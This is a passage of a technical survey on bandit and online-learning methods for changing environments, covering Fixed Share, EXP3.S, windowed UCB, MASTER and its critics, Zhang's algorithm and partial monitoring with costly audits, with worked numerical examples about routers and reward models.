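### Fixed Share and EXP3.S

Fixed Share, which Herbster and Warmuth introduced in 1998, adds one step to Hedge. After the usual update and normalisation, the selector takes a share α of the total weight and divides it equally among the K candidates:

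$$w(i) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,w(i) + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

With α = 0.001 and two candidates, no weight can fall below 0.0005. A candidate that starts at that weight needs at most ln(1,999)/0.1, or about 76, rounds to match the other's weight. In the example, B needs only about 46 rounds because it receives a new share of the weight in every round. The total loss over the 2,000 rounds drops from about 1,000 to about 60.

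Fixed Share is equivalent to running Hedge over all possible sequences of candidates, with starting weights that favour sequences with few switches. Hedge's proof then gives, for small α, a bound of approximately

$$\text{regret} \lesssim \frac{1}{\eta}\Big[\ln K + S\ln\frac{K}{\alpha} + \alpha\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)T\Big] + \frac{\eta T}{8}$$

against any sequence with S switches. Each switch costs ln(K/α)/η, which is the 76 from above. The share itself costs α(1 − 1/K)/η per round, or 0.005 in the example, even if nothing ever changes. These two costs are smallest in total when α = S/(T(1 − 1/K)), so the designer needs to know roughly how often changes occur. For one switch in 2,000 rounds the best value is 0.001, and the two costs add up to 86. With an α ten times too low they add up to 100, and with one ten times too high, to 153. It is therefore safer to guess too low.

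EXP3.S, the counterpart for bandit feedback, redistributes a small share of the weight after each EXP3 update. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, trace it to Fixed Share and note that tuning it requires knowing the number of changes in advance. When it is tuned with that number, its regret over T rounds with K candidates and S changes is of order √((S+1)KT), up to a logarithmic factor. For four candidates and 10,000 rounds, √((S+1)KT) is 200 with no changes, 283 with one and 632 with nine. The logarithmic factor roughly triples these figures.

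### What a quiet period costs under bandit feedback

A selector that observes only the chosen candidate's loss must keep picking candidates that have looked worse, to detect whether they have improved. Suppose there is no noise, A always has a loss of 0.5, and B has a loss of 1 up to some unknown round and 0 afterwards. While the selector picks A, its observations don't show whether B has improved. Over T rounds, checking B every m rounds adds at most 0.5T/m to the total loss, and the delay in detecting the improvement adds at most 0.5m. With 10,000 rounds the best choice is m = 100, which adds at most 50 from each. In general, with the best m, the sum grows as √T.

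Under full information, the selector would detect B's improvement after one round and lose only 0.5. Wei, Hong and Lu (2017) proved in *Tracking the Best Expert in Non-stationary Stochastic Environments* that, without noise and with a single change, every bandit algorithm can have a regret of about √T, while a full-information algorithm can keep its regret constant. This favours the training run with four reward models over the router, because one audit in the training run reveals the losses of all four.

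Checking less often reduces regret only while the environment stays the same. With m = 500, the checks add 10 to the regret and the delay can add as much as 250. The product of these two amounts is T/4 for every m. Garivier and Moulines proved a more general relation, that a selector's regret in an environment with a change is at least a constant times T divided by its regret in the same environment without one. UCB's regret in an unchanging environment can be as low as order log T, so a change can raise its regret to at least order T/log T.

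### Windows and discounting

Garivier and Moulines studied two versions of UCB that reduce the influence of old observations. Sliding-window UCB computes each candidate's average and bonus from the last τ rounds only. As the picks of a neglected candidate drop out of the window, its bonus grows until the selector tries it again. Discounted UCB keeps all observations but weights each one by γ raised to its age in rounds, where γ is slightly below 1, so its effective window is about 1/(1 − γ) rounds.

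The formulas for τ and γ require the length of the run and the number of changes. For 10,000 rounds and two changes, they give a window of 429 rounds, or a γ of 0.9965, which corresponds to a memory of about 283 rounds. With this tuning, both methods have regret of order √(ST) up to logarithmic factors, for S changes and a fixed gap between the candidates. When nothing changes, the selector must still re-test poor candidates in every window, so the bound on the number of wasted picks grows as T log τ/τ, compared with log T for plain UCB.

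In their first simulation, three candidates had success rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, except that the third candidate's rate was 0.9 between rounds 3,000 and 5,000. Plain UCB did best before the first change and reacted quickly to it, because it had tried the third candidate so rarely that the candidate's bonus was still large. After the second change, it took a very long time to return to the first candidate. The window and the discount adapted quickly to both changes and wasted fewer rounds than EXP3.S. The window, the discount and EXP3.S all had the benefit of being tuned to the true number of changes.

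Mendelson and Tadmor show that the window has a worst case that no choice of its length τ avoids. With a short window, the selector keeps discarding the data it needs to tell two nearly equal candidates apart. With a long window, a single change can leave it choosing the wrong candidate until the old data expire. The first problem adds about T√(K ln τ/τ) to the regret and the second adds an amount proportional to τ, so even the best τ leaves a regret of order (K ln T)^{1/3}T^{2/3}, while EXP3.S achieves about √(KT) on the same class of environments. This is compatible with the √T rate of Garivier and Moulines, who hold the gap between the candidates fixed as T grows, whereas Mendelson and Tadmor choose a gap that is hard for the given window. The difference matters mainly in extremely long runs. For four candidates and 10,000 rounds, the proven minimum regret is only 77, which is consistent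 with the window's good results in simulation.

Windows and discounts are popular because they are simple. *Agent57* (2020), a system that learned to play Atari games, used a simplified sliding-window UCB with some random picks to choose among its own policies. Some routers for language models use discounting.

### Restarts after a detected change

A selector can also keep all its data until it finds evidence of a change, and then discard it all. ArmSwitch, the algorithm of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, works in four steps.

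1. At the start, every candidate belongs to a set of possible winners, and the selector picks among them at random.
2. When the data show with high confidence that another candidate was better at some point since the start, the selector moves the loser to a set of rejected candidates.
3. It occasionally tests rejected candidates, in case one has improved.
4. When no possible winner is left, the best candidate must have changed, so the selector deletes its estimates and begins again.

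The tests in step 3 come in several lengths because an improvement of size ε takes about 1/ε² picks to detect. With four candidates and 10,000 rounds, before any restart, the selector begins a test of 4 picks, enough to detect an improvement of 0.5, about 25 times per rejected candidate, and a test of 256 picks, enough to detect an improvement of 1/16, about three times. These tests add to the loss even when nothing changes. A restart also adds to the loss, because it discards what the selector had learned about candidates that stayed the same. ArmSwitch requires T as an input but not the number of changes, an advantage that the next section examines.

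### Measuring change by its size

The number of switches S treats a large reversal and a trivial one alike. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, measure instead how far the candidates' expected losses move. Writing μₜ(i) for the expected loss of candidate i in round t, they require that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_i \big|\mu_{t+1}(i)-\mu_t(i)\big| \le V,$$

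and call V the variation budget. One jump of 0.8 uses 0.8 of the budget, and so does a drift of 0.8 spread over the whole run.

The best achievable regret under this budget follows from a trade-off between noisy and stale data. Suppose the selector uses only data from a window of w rounds.

- *Noise.* Each of the K candidates gets about w/K observations, so the error in its average is about √(K/w). Over T rounds, mistakes of that size cost about T√(K/w).
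- *Staleness.* If the expected losses move by v within a window, old data can mislead the selector by about v in each of its w rounds. Over all windows this adds up to about wV.

A longer window reduces the first cost and increases the second. They are equal at w = K^{1/3}(T/V)^{2/3}, and each is then

$$(KV)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

With four candidates, 10,000 rounds and V = 1, the window is 737 rounds and the regret is of order 737. Raising V to 8 shortens the window to 184 rounds and doubles the regret.

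Besbes and colleagues achieve this rate, up to a logarithmic factor in K, with Rexp3, an algorithm that runs EXP3 and restarts it from equal weights about every w rounds. The designer must know both T and V to set this interval. They also proved that no algorithm has a better rate. In their construction, the environment picks a new best candidate at random at the start of every block of w rounds and gives it an advantage of about √(K/w), which is too small to detect before the block ends. If V grows in proportion to T, regret does too, so the average regret per round does not shrink to zero.

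In simulations with two candidates and a fixed budget of V = 3, Rexp3's regret grew at an estimated rate of T^{0.70}, close to the theoretical T^{0.67}. When the budget grew with the length of the run, as V = 3√T, the estimate was T^{0.92}, further from the theoretical T^{0.83}. In these runs of up to 40,000 rounds, frequent change therefore increased regret more than the theory suggests.

Whether S or V gives the better guarantee depends on the kind of change. With four candidates, 10,000 rounds and one jump of 0.8, the rate in S is 283 and the rate in V is 684. Now suppose A's loss is always 0.5, B's alternates between 0.495 and 0.505 every 100 rounds, and the other two candidates are worse. The best candidate switches 99 times, so the rate in S is 2,000, but V is only 0.99, so the rate in V is 734. Both rates are far too pessimistic here, because always choosing A would give a regret of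 25.

The exponent 2/3 comes from noise in the losses. Wei, Hong and Lu showed that if the losses don't vary randomly around their expected values, a bandit algorithm can achieve regret of about √(VT), ignoring K, which is 100 for V = 1 and 10,000 rounds. A router that grades replies more consistently can therefore forget old losses faster.

### When only the inputs change

All of these methods discard data, which is a mistake if only the mix of prompts has changed, not the models. Suppose 95 percent of a router's recent prompts were about coding and the rest were legal. A window of 400 rounds then holds about 20 legal prompts, or five for each of four models. If legal prompts become common again, the router must relearn what it had learned a month earlier. A selector that uses features of the input and keeps its old data avoids this relearning.

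A selector that uses a model of the losses to follow a change in the environment needs that model to be right. Suppose a language model earns a reward of 0.9 on short prompts, 0.5 on medium ones and 0.9 on long ones, and the selector models reward as a linear function of length. If all prompts so far were short or medium, the fitted line predicts 0.1 for long prompts. When long prompts arrive, the selector avoids the language model, even though it is good at them and has not changed.

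Suk and Kpotufe (2020), in *Self-Tuning Bandits over Unknown Covariate-Shifts*, avoid the linear assumption. They study covariate shift (a change in the inputs alone) and assume only that similar inputs have similar expected rewards, with a known limit on how fast the rewards can vary. Their algorithm divides the space of inputs into boxes, each of which splits into smaller boxes. For a new input, it uses the smallest box around it that holds enough past inputs, roughly 1/r² for a box of side r. It drops every candidate whose average reward in the box is clearly below the highest, and picks at random among the rest. The algorithm does not need to detect the shift, because old observations in a box are still valid and new ones add to them.

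How much the old data help depends on how well the old inputs cover the region where the new ones fall. Suk and Kpotufe measure this with a transfer exponent g. It is the smallest number such that every ball of diameter r has at least a constant times r^g as much probability under the old distribution as under the new one. If g = 0, the old inputs cover the new region well. If g is infinite, some new inputs fall where there were none before. In terms of the rate, n old rounds are then worth about

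$$n^{(2+a+d)/(2+a+d+g)}$$

new ones, where d is the dimension of the new inputs and a is larger when close calls between the best two candidates are rarer. For d = 2, a = 1 and 10,000 old rounds, this is 10,000 new rounds at g = 0, about 2,150 at g = 1, and 100 at g = 5. Simulations with three candidates and two-dimensional inputs confirmed that old data helped, and that they helped less as g increased.

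The result is hard to use for language models because the bound depends on d. With a = 1 and no old data, the regret per round falls as n^{−2/(3+d)}, ignoring constants. After 10,000 rounds, this rate gives 0.025 for d = 2 but 0.71 for d = 50. Numerical descriptions of prompts often have hundreds of coordinates. The relevant dimension is that of the region real prompts occupy, which may be much smaller, but a designer would have to reduce it to a handful before the guarantee became useful.

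### Weights over successive saved models

A system that trains online produces a series of models, and earlier ones may suit inputs that the latest one handles badly. *AdaO2B* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses this for recommender systems, where constantly updating a live model takes a lot of resources. It keeps ten models saved during training. A small neural network takes the options available in a round as input and gives each saved model a weight. The weighted average of the models' reward estimates then determines the choice. The network learns from logged data by reducing the squared difference between this average and the observed reward. Both the saved models and the network are frozen in service, so the same input gets the same weights regardless of the date.

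The comparison methods were fixed rules, such as using the last model, averaging the models or taking a majority vote. The test also included a system that kept learning on the test data. The synthetic data had ten options per round and inputs that shifted between training and test. The other data came from KuaiRec, a video-recommendation dataset with 6,980 users and 973 videos. A fitted model of user taste generated its feedback. The table shows average rewards for three underlying bandit algorithms, each with AdaO2B's best method of selecting the ten models.

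| Data and underlying algorithm | Best fixed rule | AdaO2B | Continued online learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, batched LinUCB | 0.739 | 0.785 | 0.764 |
| Synthetic, batched EXP3 | 0.644 | 0.738 | 0.667 |
| Synthetic, batched Thompson sampling | 0.749 | 0.781 | 0.765 |
| KuaiRec, batched LinUCB | 0.546 | 0.556 | 0.603 |
| KuaiRec, batched EXP3 | 0.572 | 0.586 | 0.582 |
| KuaiRec, batched Thompson sampling | 0.570 | 0.583 | 0.606 |

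AdaO2B beat every fixed rule. On the synthetic data it also beat continued learning, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the exploration that the online system still had to do. On KuaiRec, continued learning did better than AdaO2B with two of the three algorithms. With LinUCB, AdaO2B closed only 18 percent of the gap between the best fixed rule and continued learning, and with Thompson sampling it closed only 37 percent.

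The theory behind AdaO2B assumes that the relation between inputs and rewards is fixed. If a provider changes a model without notice, the network keeps giving weights that suited the old version, and the frozen system has no way to correct them.

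## Can a method adapt without knowing how often the environment changes?

The methods that follow a change have settings that depend on how often changes occur, and a designer rarely knows this in advance. For EXP3.S, the version of EXP3 that keeps redistributing a little weight, Zhang gives the regret bound over T rounds with K candidates and S switches as a constant times

$$\frac{(S+1)\log T}{\eta} + \eta K T.$$

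The first term is the extra loss incurred while the weight moves to a new best candidate, and it falls as the learning rate η rises. The second is the extra loss from reacting to noisy loss estimates, and it grows with η. The best compromise is η = √((S+1) log T/(KT)), which depends on S. The table shows the effect of guessing S wrong, for four candidates and a million rounds, leaving out the constant.

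| Learning rate | Bound with no switches | Bound with 99 switches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0019, tuned for no switches | 14,900 | 751,000 |
| 0.019, tuned for 99 switches | 75,100 | 149,000 |

With 99 switches, the rate tuned for none gives a bound about five times the best one. The opposite mistake costs the same factor.

Smaller errors do little harm. If the guess for S + 1 is too high or too low by a factor of four, the bound rises by only 25 percent. A company that knows its providers update their models about once a month can tune for that rate. Methods that adapt by themselves are useful when the number of changes could as easily be zero as a hundred.

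Under full information, a selector can run several copies of an algorithm with different learning rates and weight them by their losses, because it can compute what each copy would have lost. Chen and colleagues combined copies in this way while adding little regret, and their bounds extend to switching regret. Under bandit feedback, the selector sees the loss of only one pick per round, so trying another learning rate uses up rounds.

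### Random losses whose averages change

The problem is easier if each candidate's losses vary randomly around an expected value that changes from time to time. AdSwitch, an algorithm by Auer, Gajane and Ortner, was the first to achieve near-optimal regret in this setting without being given the number of changes. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues based ArmSwitch on it. Both algorithms reject poor candidates, occasionally retest them and restart after a change. Unlike ArmSwitch, AdSwitch picks among the remaining candidates in turn.

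The schedule of the tests is what replaces knowledge of S. In each round, ArmSwitch begins a test for an improvement of size ε in a rejected candidate with probability

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{s}{KT}},$$

where s is 1 at the start and rises by 1 with each restart. Suppose a rejected candidate becomes better than the others by ε. The selector loses ε per round while it waits for a suitable test, so the expected loss during the wait is √(KT/s), whatever ε is. With four candidates and 10,000 rounds, before any restart, it is 200: either 400 rounds at 0.5 each or 3,200 rounds at 1/16 each. Adding this up over S + 1 periods gives about 2√((S+1)KT), which is the rate that a well-tuned EXP3.S achieves.

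The tests add a similar amount. Each test of a bad candidate adds at most about 1/ε, because the algorithm stops the test early if the candidate is clearly worse. Over all candidates and rounds, the tests of one length therefore add about √(sKT). The algorithm tests more often as restarts accumulate, and after nine restarts it tests about three times as often as at the beginning.

AdSwitch reacts to any change in the losses, while ArmSwitch reacts only when the best candidate changes. Expected rewards may therefore vary without ArmSwitch reacting, which makes it unsafe for ArmSwitch to pick candidates in turn. Suppose that A and B both earn a reward of 1 in odd rounds and 0 in even rounds. A selector that alternates between them could pick A in every odd round and B in every even round, and conclude that A always earns 1 and B always earns 0. ArmSwitch therefore picks at random, and it compares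 two candidates only over rounds in which it could have picked either.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that Suk and Kpotufe obtained similar results independently. Suk and Kpotufe count only significant shifts. A shift is significant when every candidate has built up substantial regret at some point since the previous significant shift. In the earlier example, where B's loss alternates just above and below A's, none of the 99 changes in the best candidate is significant, because a selector that always picks A loses very little.

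### MASTER and its critics

AdSwitch and ArmSwitch are complete algorithms for choosing among K candidates. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, proposed a more general method called MASTER, which takes an existing selector for unchanging environments and decides when to restart it. The selector must supply an optimistic estimate of the best achievable reward, as UCB does. The theorem for MASTER promises regret of order √((M+1)T) for M changes in the losses, or V^{1/3}T^{2/3} + √T for a variation budget V, whichever is smaller, without knowing M or V. (Both rates leave out logarithms and the number of candidates.)

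MASTER divides time into blocks and, within each block, randomly schedules copies of the selector that run for different lengths of time. In the simplest version of the schedule, a block of 1,024 rounds has one copy that covers the whole block. Each quarter of the block also gets its own copy with probability 1/2, and each of the 64 stretches of 16 rounds gets one with probability 1/8. In every round, the shortest scheduled copy picks a candidate and learns from the result, while the others pause. A new copy has no record of past losses, so it tries the candidates that the longer copies have rejected. Short copies can detect large changes quickly, and long ones can detect small changes.

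Two tests decide when to restart. Test 1 looks for improvement: it triggers if the average reward of a copy that has just finished is far above the lowest optimistic estimate in the block so far. Test 2 looks for decline: it triggers if the rewards since the start of the block have fallen far short of the optimistic estimates. In both tests, "far" means a multiple of

$$\hat\rho(t) = \frac{6(\log_2 T+1)\log(T/\delta)}{\sqrt t},$$

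at the least, where t is the number of rounds in the comparison and δ is the permitted probability of error. The multiple is 9 for Test 1 and 3 for Test 2.

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, pointed out that these thresholds cannot be reached in any run of realistic length. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither difference can exceed 1. In a run of 100,000 rounds, however, the thresholds are at least 34.6 for Test 1 and 11.5 for Test 2, even with the most favourable δ. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that MASTER needs at least 1.24 billion rounds before both thresholds can be reached. Test 1 determines that figure, and the same calculation gives about 80 million for Test 2 alone. With the settings that Wei and Luo propose for two candidates, the minimum is 143 billion. The regret bound is also larger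 than T, and therefore uninformative, up to about 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds.

Simulations with five candidates and 100,000 rounds agreed with the calculation. MASTER flagged no changes in any setting, with 4,000 runs per setting, and performed much like a selector that restarts at random. When the expected rewards changed ten times, at even intervals and by 0.1 to 0.4, an algorithm with a dedicated change detector flagged 8.3 changes on average. It flagged only 1.2 in a harder version, where each change lifted the worst candidate slightly above the best.

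The same three critics, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, later questioned the proof as well. *DARLING* (2026) points to a lemma that uses the probability that a short copy starts at a given moment, given that the block has not yet ended. The proof takes this to be the probability in the original random schedule. But a block can end because a copy detected a change, so a block's still running is evidence about which copies have started. The critics doubt that the proof can be easily repaired, and a follow-up by Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, states that the error invalidates the published proof. Wei and Luo do not appear to have replied in print, and Zhang's paper of September 2026 still lists the theorem among known results. The theorem may be true even if its proof is wrong. For a plain choice among K candidates,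 the theorem matters little because AdSwitch and ArmSwitch have their own proofs. Losing it would matter more for selectors that use features of the input, such as LinUCB.

The critics' alternative, Detection Augmented Learning (DAL), combines an ordinary selector with a change detector and forced picks. At regular intervals, it picks each candidate in a chosen set once, however bad it looks, and passes the results to the detector. The detector splits a candidate's record into an earlier and a later part at every possible point and measures how much better two separate averages explain the data than a single one. Suppose a candidate failed in 10 of its first 50 forced picks and in 30 of the next 50. This record is about 5,600 times as likely under two failure rates, 0.2 and 0.6, as under a single rate of 0.4. If this ratio exceeds a limit set by the tolerated rate of false alarms, DAL restarts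 the selector.

DAL does not need to know the number of changes, but its guarantee holds only if the changes are large enough to detect and far enough apart. It also restarts after any detected change, even one that leaves the best candidate the same. Gerogiannis and colleagues, who developed DAL, report that it beat all the competing methods in their tests on nine types of bandit problem. The calculation involving MASTER's thresholds does not depend on those tests and is easy to check.

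### Arbitrary losses and bandit-over-bandit

ArmSwitch's guarantee is weak if the best candidate changes in almost every round. A sequence of candidates with only a few switches may still do well in such an environment, and a designer might want low regret against every such sequence without knowing in advance which number of switches, S, gives the most useful comparison. In this setting, the losses can be arbitrary and need not stay near a stable average between changes.

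Cheung and colleagues developed a generic approach called bandit-over-bandit. As Marinov and Zimmert (2021) describe it in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, the algorithm divides the run into epochs of equal length. At the start of each epoch, an upper-level EXP3 picks a learning rate from a short list, and a fresh copy of EXP3.S uses that rate until the epoch ends. The upper level then uses the copy's average loss as the loss for that learning rate.

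The approach works against an oblivious adversary, but at a high price. With epochs of length B and logarithms left out, the restarts cost about √(KB) in each of T/B epochs, or T√(K/B) in total. The upper level makes only T/B choices, each of which affects B rounds, so its own regret is about √(BT). The sum is smallest near B = √(KT), where each part is

$$K^{1/4}\,T^{3/4}.$$

With four candidates and a million rounds, an epoch lasts 2,000 rounds and this overhead is about 44,700. The rate for a well-tuned EXP3.S is 2,000 with no switches and reaches 44,700 only at about 500 switches. With fewer switches, searching for the learning rate adds more to the regret bound than following the changes does.

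### The impossibility result for adaptive adversaries

Marinov and Zimmert proved that, against an adaptive adversary, no bandit algorithm can be optimal for every S at once. If an algorithm guarantees regret of order C√(KT) against sequences with one switch, then for every S above about C² there is an environment in which its regret against sequences with S switches is at least of order

$$\frac{S}{C}\sqrt{KT},$$

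up to the maximum of T. An algorithm that is optimal for one switch has a constant C, so its regret grows in proportion to S instead of √S. For S = 100, choosing C = 10 reduces the rate from 100√(KT) to the optimal 10√(KT), but the algorithm then has the same 10√(KT) against a single switch. The bound for EXP3.S with a fixed learning rate follows the same trade-off, apart from logarithms. Against an adaptive adversary, then, a clever scheme for adjusting the rate cannot do fundamentally better than a fixed guess.

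The proof uses an environment that changes in response to exploration. Suppose there are five candidates. The first four look alike, but one has an expected loss of 0.49 and the other three have 0.5. The fifth is a safe choice with an expected loss of 0.49125. After the selector has tried the first four a total of 209 times, which is too few to identify the best one reliably, the environment draws a new best candidate at random and the search starts again. This happens S times, and then all losses drop to zero.

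A selector that keeps searching for the best candidate loses to the safe candidate in every phase and never benefits from what it learns. To keep its regret against the safe candidate low, it must stop searching at some point. The adversary then never ends the phase, so the selector misses the best candidate's small advantage for the rest of the run. The adversary sets the size of that advantage so that every algorithm has high regret in one of these two cases. Telling the selector when each phase begins does not help, because the hard part is finding the new best candidate.

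Bandit-over-bandit fails here, even though each of its two levels has a guarantee against adaptive adversaries when used alone. Those guarantees hold when the adversary can react to past picks but not to the current one. The upper level picks a learning rate that stays in use for a whole epoch, so the adversary can watch the picks that result from this rate and adjust the losses before the epoch ends.

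### Zhang's algorithm for oblivious adversaries

This left open whether a selector could be optimal for every S when the losses are fixed in advance. Zhang proved that it can, using a single algorithm that needs to know K and T but not S. Its expected regret is at most a constant times √((S+1)KT) log⁴T for every S.

The algorithm starts with a slow main learner, a version of EXP3.S with a low learning rate. If this learner has high regret against a sequence with few switches, there must be stretches in which some fixed candidate does much better. The algorithm therefore searches for such stretches, without trying to estimate S or locate the switches.

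The search uses dyadic intervals, whose lengths are powers of two: every single round, rounds 1–2 and 3–4, rounds 1–4 and 5–8, and so on. A small test learner starts on each interval. A few intervals are enough to cover any stretch of rounds exactly. For example, round 4, rounds 5–8, rounds 9–12 and round 13 cover rounds 4 to 13. In a run of a million rounds, at most 20 test learners are active at once.

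The whole run, though, has about two million intervals, and in most of them no candidate is much better than the main learner. If every test learner began with equal weights on the four candidates and on the option of following the main learner, its starting penalty would be ln 5, or 1.6, before division by its learning rate. Over two million intervals, these penalties would total 3.2 million. Zhang instead gives the main learner a prior weight of T/(T+1) and divides the remaining 1/(T+1) equally among the candidates. The penalty for following the main learner is then about one millionth per interval, or 2 in total. The penalty for moving to a particular candidate is about 15, which is acceptable on the few intervals where that candidate is much better.

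The algorithm must also set each test learner's learning rate without knowing how large an improvement the learner's interval contains. It draws the rate at random, with high rates less likely than low ones. The learner can detect a large improvement at almost any rate but a small one only at a high rate, though missing a small improvement adds less to the total loss.

In each round, a coin flip decides whether the main learner or the test learners use the feedback. In a main round, the selector samples a candidate from the main learner's probabilities q and updates only the main learner. In a test round, q stays fixed while the test learners shift a little probability towards the candidates they favour, which gives probabilities p. All the test learners then learn from the result using implicit exploration. This separation prevents the tests from influencing the learner they evaluate.

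After each test round in which the selector picked candidate i and observed the loss ℓ, the algorithm adds

$$\ell\left(\frac{q(i)}{p(i)}-1\right)$$

to a running total. On average, this equals the expected loss under q minus the expected loss under p. Take two candidates with losses 1 and 0, q = (0.5, 0.5) and, with an exaggerated shift, p = (0.4, 0.6). The selector picks the first candidate with probability 0.4 and adds 0.25, so the average addition is 0.1, exactly the difference between expected losses of 0.5 and 0.4.

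When the total reaches 4KTη, the algorithm doubles the main learner's rate η, resets its weights to equal values and starts a new total. A higher rate makes the main learner more sensitive to noise, which adds at most ηKT to the bound. By the time the rate doubles, the tests have already lowered the bound enough to offset this increase.

The theorem settles what the best rate is, but it has little practical value so far, for much the same reason as MASTER's. Even if the constant in the bound were 1, the bound for four candidates and no switches would exceed T in any run shorter than about 1.5 trillion rounds. Under the doubling rule, the rate for four candidates cannot double even once in a run of fewer than about 100 billion rounds. Zhang's settings keep p so close to q that one round can add at most 1/(L − 1) to the total, where L is about 8 log T, and the first doubling requires a total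 of 4L√(KT). Zhang reports no simulations, and a practical version would need much less cautious settings.

### Which theorem applies to a training run

The two theorems are compatible because they concern different adversaries. Zhang's proof relies on losses fixed before the algorithm makes any random choice. If a candidate is better than the main learner on some interval, its losses there stay the same whether or not a test learner explores it. In Marinov and Zimmert's environment, exploration triggers the next change, so the advantage disappears before the selector can use it.

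A training run is an adaptive environment because the selector's choices affect the later data, whereas a router's environment is roughly oblivious. Zhang's guarantee therefore does not cover training runs, and Marinov and Zimmert proved that no selector with bandit feedback can offer the same guarantee for all adaptive environments. But their result concerns the worst case, and although a policy in training changes in response to labels, nothing makes it change just as the selector is about to identify the best reward model.

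The impossibility also depends on bandit feedback. Marinov and Zimmert note that under full information, algorithms can adapt to the difficulty of the comparison in a way that bandit algorithms cannot. An audit in the training run provides full information, so a selector there could adapt to an unknown number of switches if the developer could audit every round, even though the selector's choices influence the data.

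## Which kinds of feedback are enough to learn from?

The selectors described so far learn from true losses, but many deployed systems receive only surrogate scores such as clicks. These scores can miss harm, because a reply that pleases the user can still be harmful. Partial monitoring is the theory of learning from signals that differ from the loss, and it establishes how fast regret must grow for a given kind of feedback. Nearly all its results concern static regret, so only the final part below covers changing environments.

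### Losses and signals

A partial monitoring game has finite sets of actions and outcomes. In each round the environment picks an outcome x, and the selector picks an action a without observing x. An action is usually the choice of a candidate, but it can also be an audit. The loss matrix gives the loss L(a, x), and the signal matrix gives the symbol Φ(a, x) that the selector observes. The selector has both matrices in advance, but during the run it observes only the symbols. Under bandit feedback the symbol is the chosen candidate's loss, and under full information it is the list of all losses.

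Suppose two policies, A and B, answer medical questions. Users like both equally, but on each question exactly one would give advice that harms the user later.

| Action | Loss if A's advice is harmful | Loss if B's advice is harmful | Signal in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use A | 1 | 0 | "satisfied" |
| Use B | 0 | 1 | "satisfied" |

No selector can learn anything here. Compare an environment where A's advice is always harmful with one where B's always is. The selector sees "satisfied" in every round of both, so on average it uses A equally often in both. If it uses A in half the rounds, it loses T/2 in each environment, and any other share makes one of the two worse. The better policy loses nothing. The regret is therefore at least T/2 in one of the environments, or 500,000 over a million rounds. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, use the same game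 as their example of a hopeless one. More users would not help, because their reactions contain no information about the difference. (A later section looks at real cases of unobserved harm.)

### Neighbours and observability

To choose well, a selector needs to know only which action has the lower loss, not the losses themselves. The theory's test is therefore whether the signals determine the differences between losses, and it applies only to pairs of actions that compete directly.

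Let u(x) be the share of rounds with outcome x. The cell of action a is the set of all such frequencies for which a is the best choice:

$$C_a=\Big\{u:\ \sum_x u(x)L(a,x)\le \sum_x u(x)L(b,x)\ \text{ for every action } b\Big\}.$$

Two actions are neighbours if their cells share a border, meaning a set with one dimension fewer than the cells. In the example, A is best if its advice is harmful in fewer than half the rounds, and B is best if that advice is harmful in more than half. Their cells meet at one half, so A and B are neighbours.

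A game is globally observable if, for every pair of neighbours a and b, there is a function w of actions and symbols such that

$$\sum_{j} w\big(j,\Phi(j,x)\big)=L(a,x)-L(b,x)\quad\text{for every outcome } x.$$

The selector can calculate the difference in loss by combining the symbols that the actions would produce. It observes only one of these symbols per round, but importance weighting, as in EXP3, makes its estimate of the difference correct on average.

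A game is locally observable if the formula works with the symbols of a and b alone. (The general definition also admits actions whose losses are a weighted average of those of a and b.) The selector can then compare two close competitors by using them, which loses little while they are close.

Suppose that user ratings of A and B equal the true loss plus an amount that depends on the users' mood that day, but not on the policy. No rating reveals a loss, but subtracting B's rating from A's cancels the mood and gives the difference between their losses, so the game is locally observable. If users instead prefer A's tone, the distortion depends on the policy, and the selector cannot separate it from a real difference in quality.

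The classification theorem places every finite game in one of four classes.

| Class | Condition | Growth of the best achievable regret | Size at a million rounds, without constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is best whatever the outcomes | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | Locally observable | √T | 1,000 |
| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | T^{2/3} | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | Not globally observable | T | 1,000,000 |

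Several groups proved parts of the theorem over about a decade. Lattimore and Szepesvári proved the last remaining case, which involves actions that can tie for best but are never the only best choice. Because both matrices are known in advance, a designer can determine the class before the system runs. The hard part in practice is writing matrices that describe the real system correctly.

### What an audit costs

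Now suppose the selector can send any question to a doctor, who determines which of the two policies would give harmful advice. This audit adds c to any loss from the reply the user receives. An audit never reduces the loss in its own round, so A and B remain neighbours. Its result gives their difference in loss, +1 if A's advice is harmful and −1 if B's is, but using A or B without an audit reveals nothing. The game is therefore globally but not locally observable, and the best achievable regret grows as T^{2/3}.

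A short calculation shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose the selector audits the first m rounds and then always uses the policy that did better in them. The audits cost cm. The estimated difference between the policies has an error of about 1/√m, so the selector may choose a policy that is worse by that much, which costs up to about T/√m over the run. The total is

$$cm+\frac{T}{\sqrt m},\qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad m=\Big(\frac{T}{2c}\Big)^{2/3}.$$

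The minimum total is about 1.9 c^{1/3}T^{2/3}. For a million rounds and c = 1, the best number of audits is about 6,300, or one round in 159. The audits add 6,300 to the total and the possible mistake adds 12,600, for 18,900 altogether. If each audit adds only 0.1, the best number rises to 29,200 and the total falls to about 8,800. When c is below 1/(2√T), or 0.0005 here, auditing every round is best, and the rate returns to √T.

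A better audit schedule would not change the exponent. If one policy is better by 0.01, detecting the difference takes about 1/0.01² = 10,000 audits, which add 10,000 to the total loss. Failing to detect it adds 0.01 in each of a million rounds, which is also 10,000.

Tsuchiya and Ito (2024), in *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning*, give a bound for K candidates when the selector pays c for each loss it observes. It is of order

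$$(cK\ln K)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}+\sqrt{T\ln K},$$

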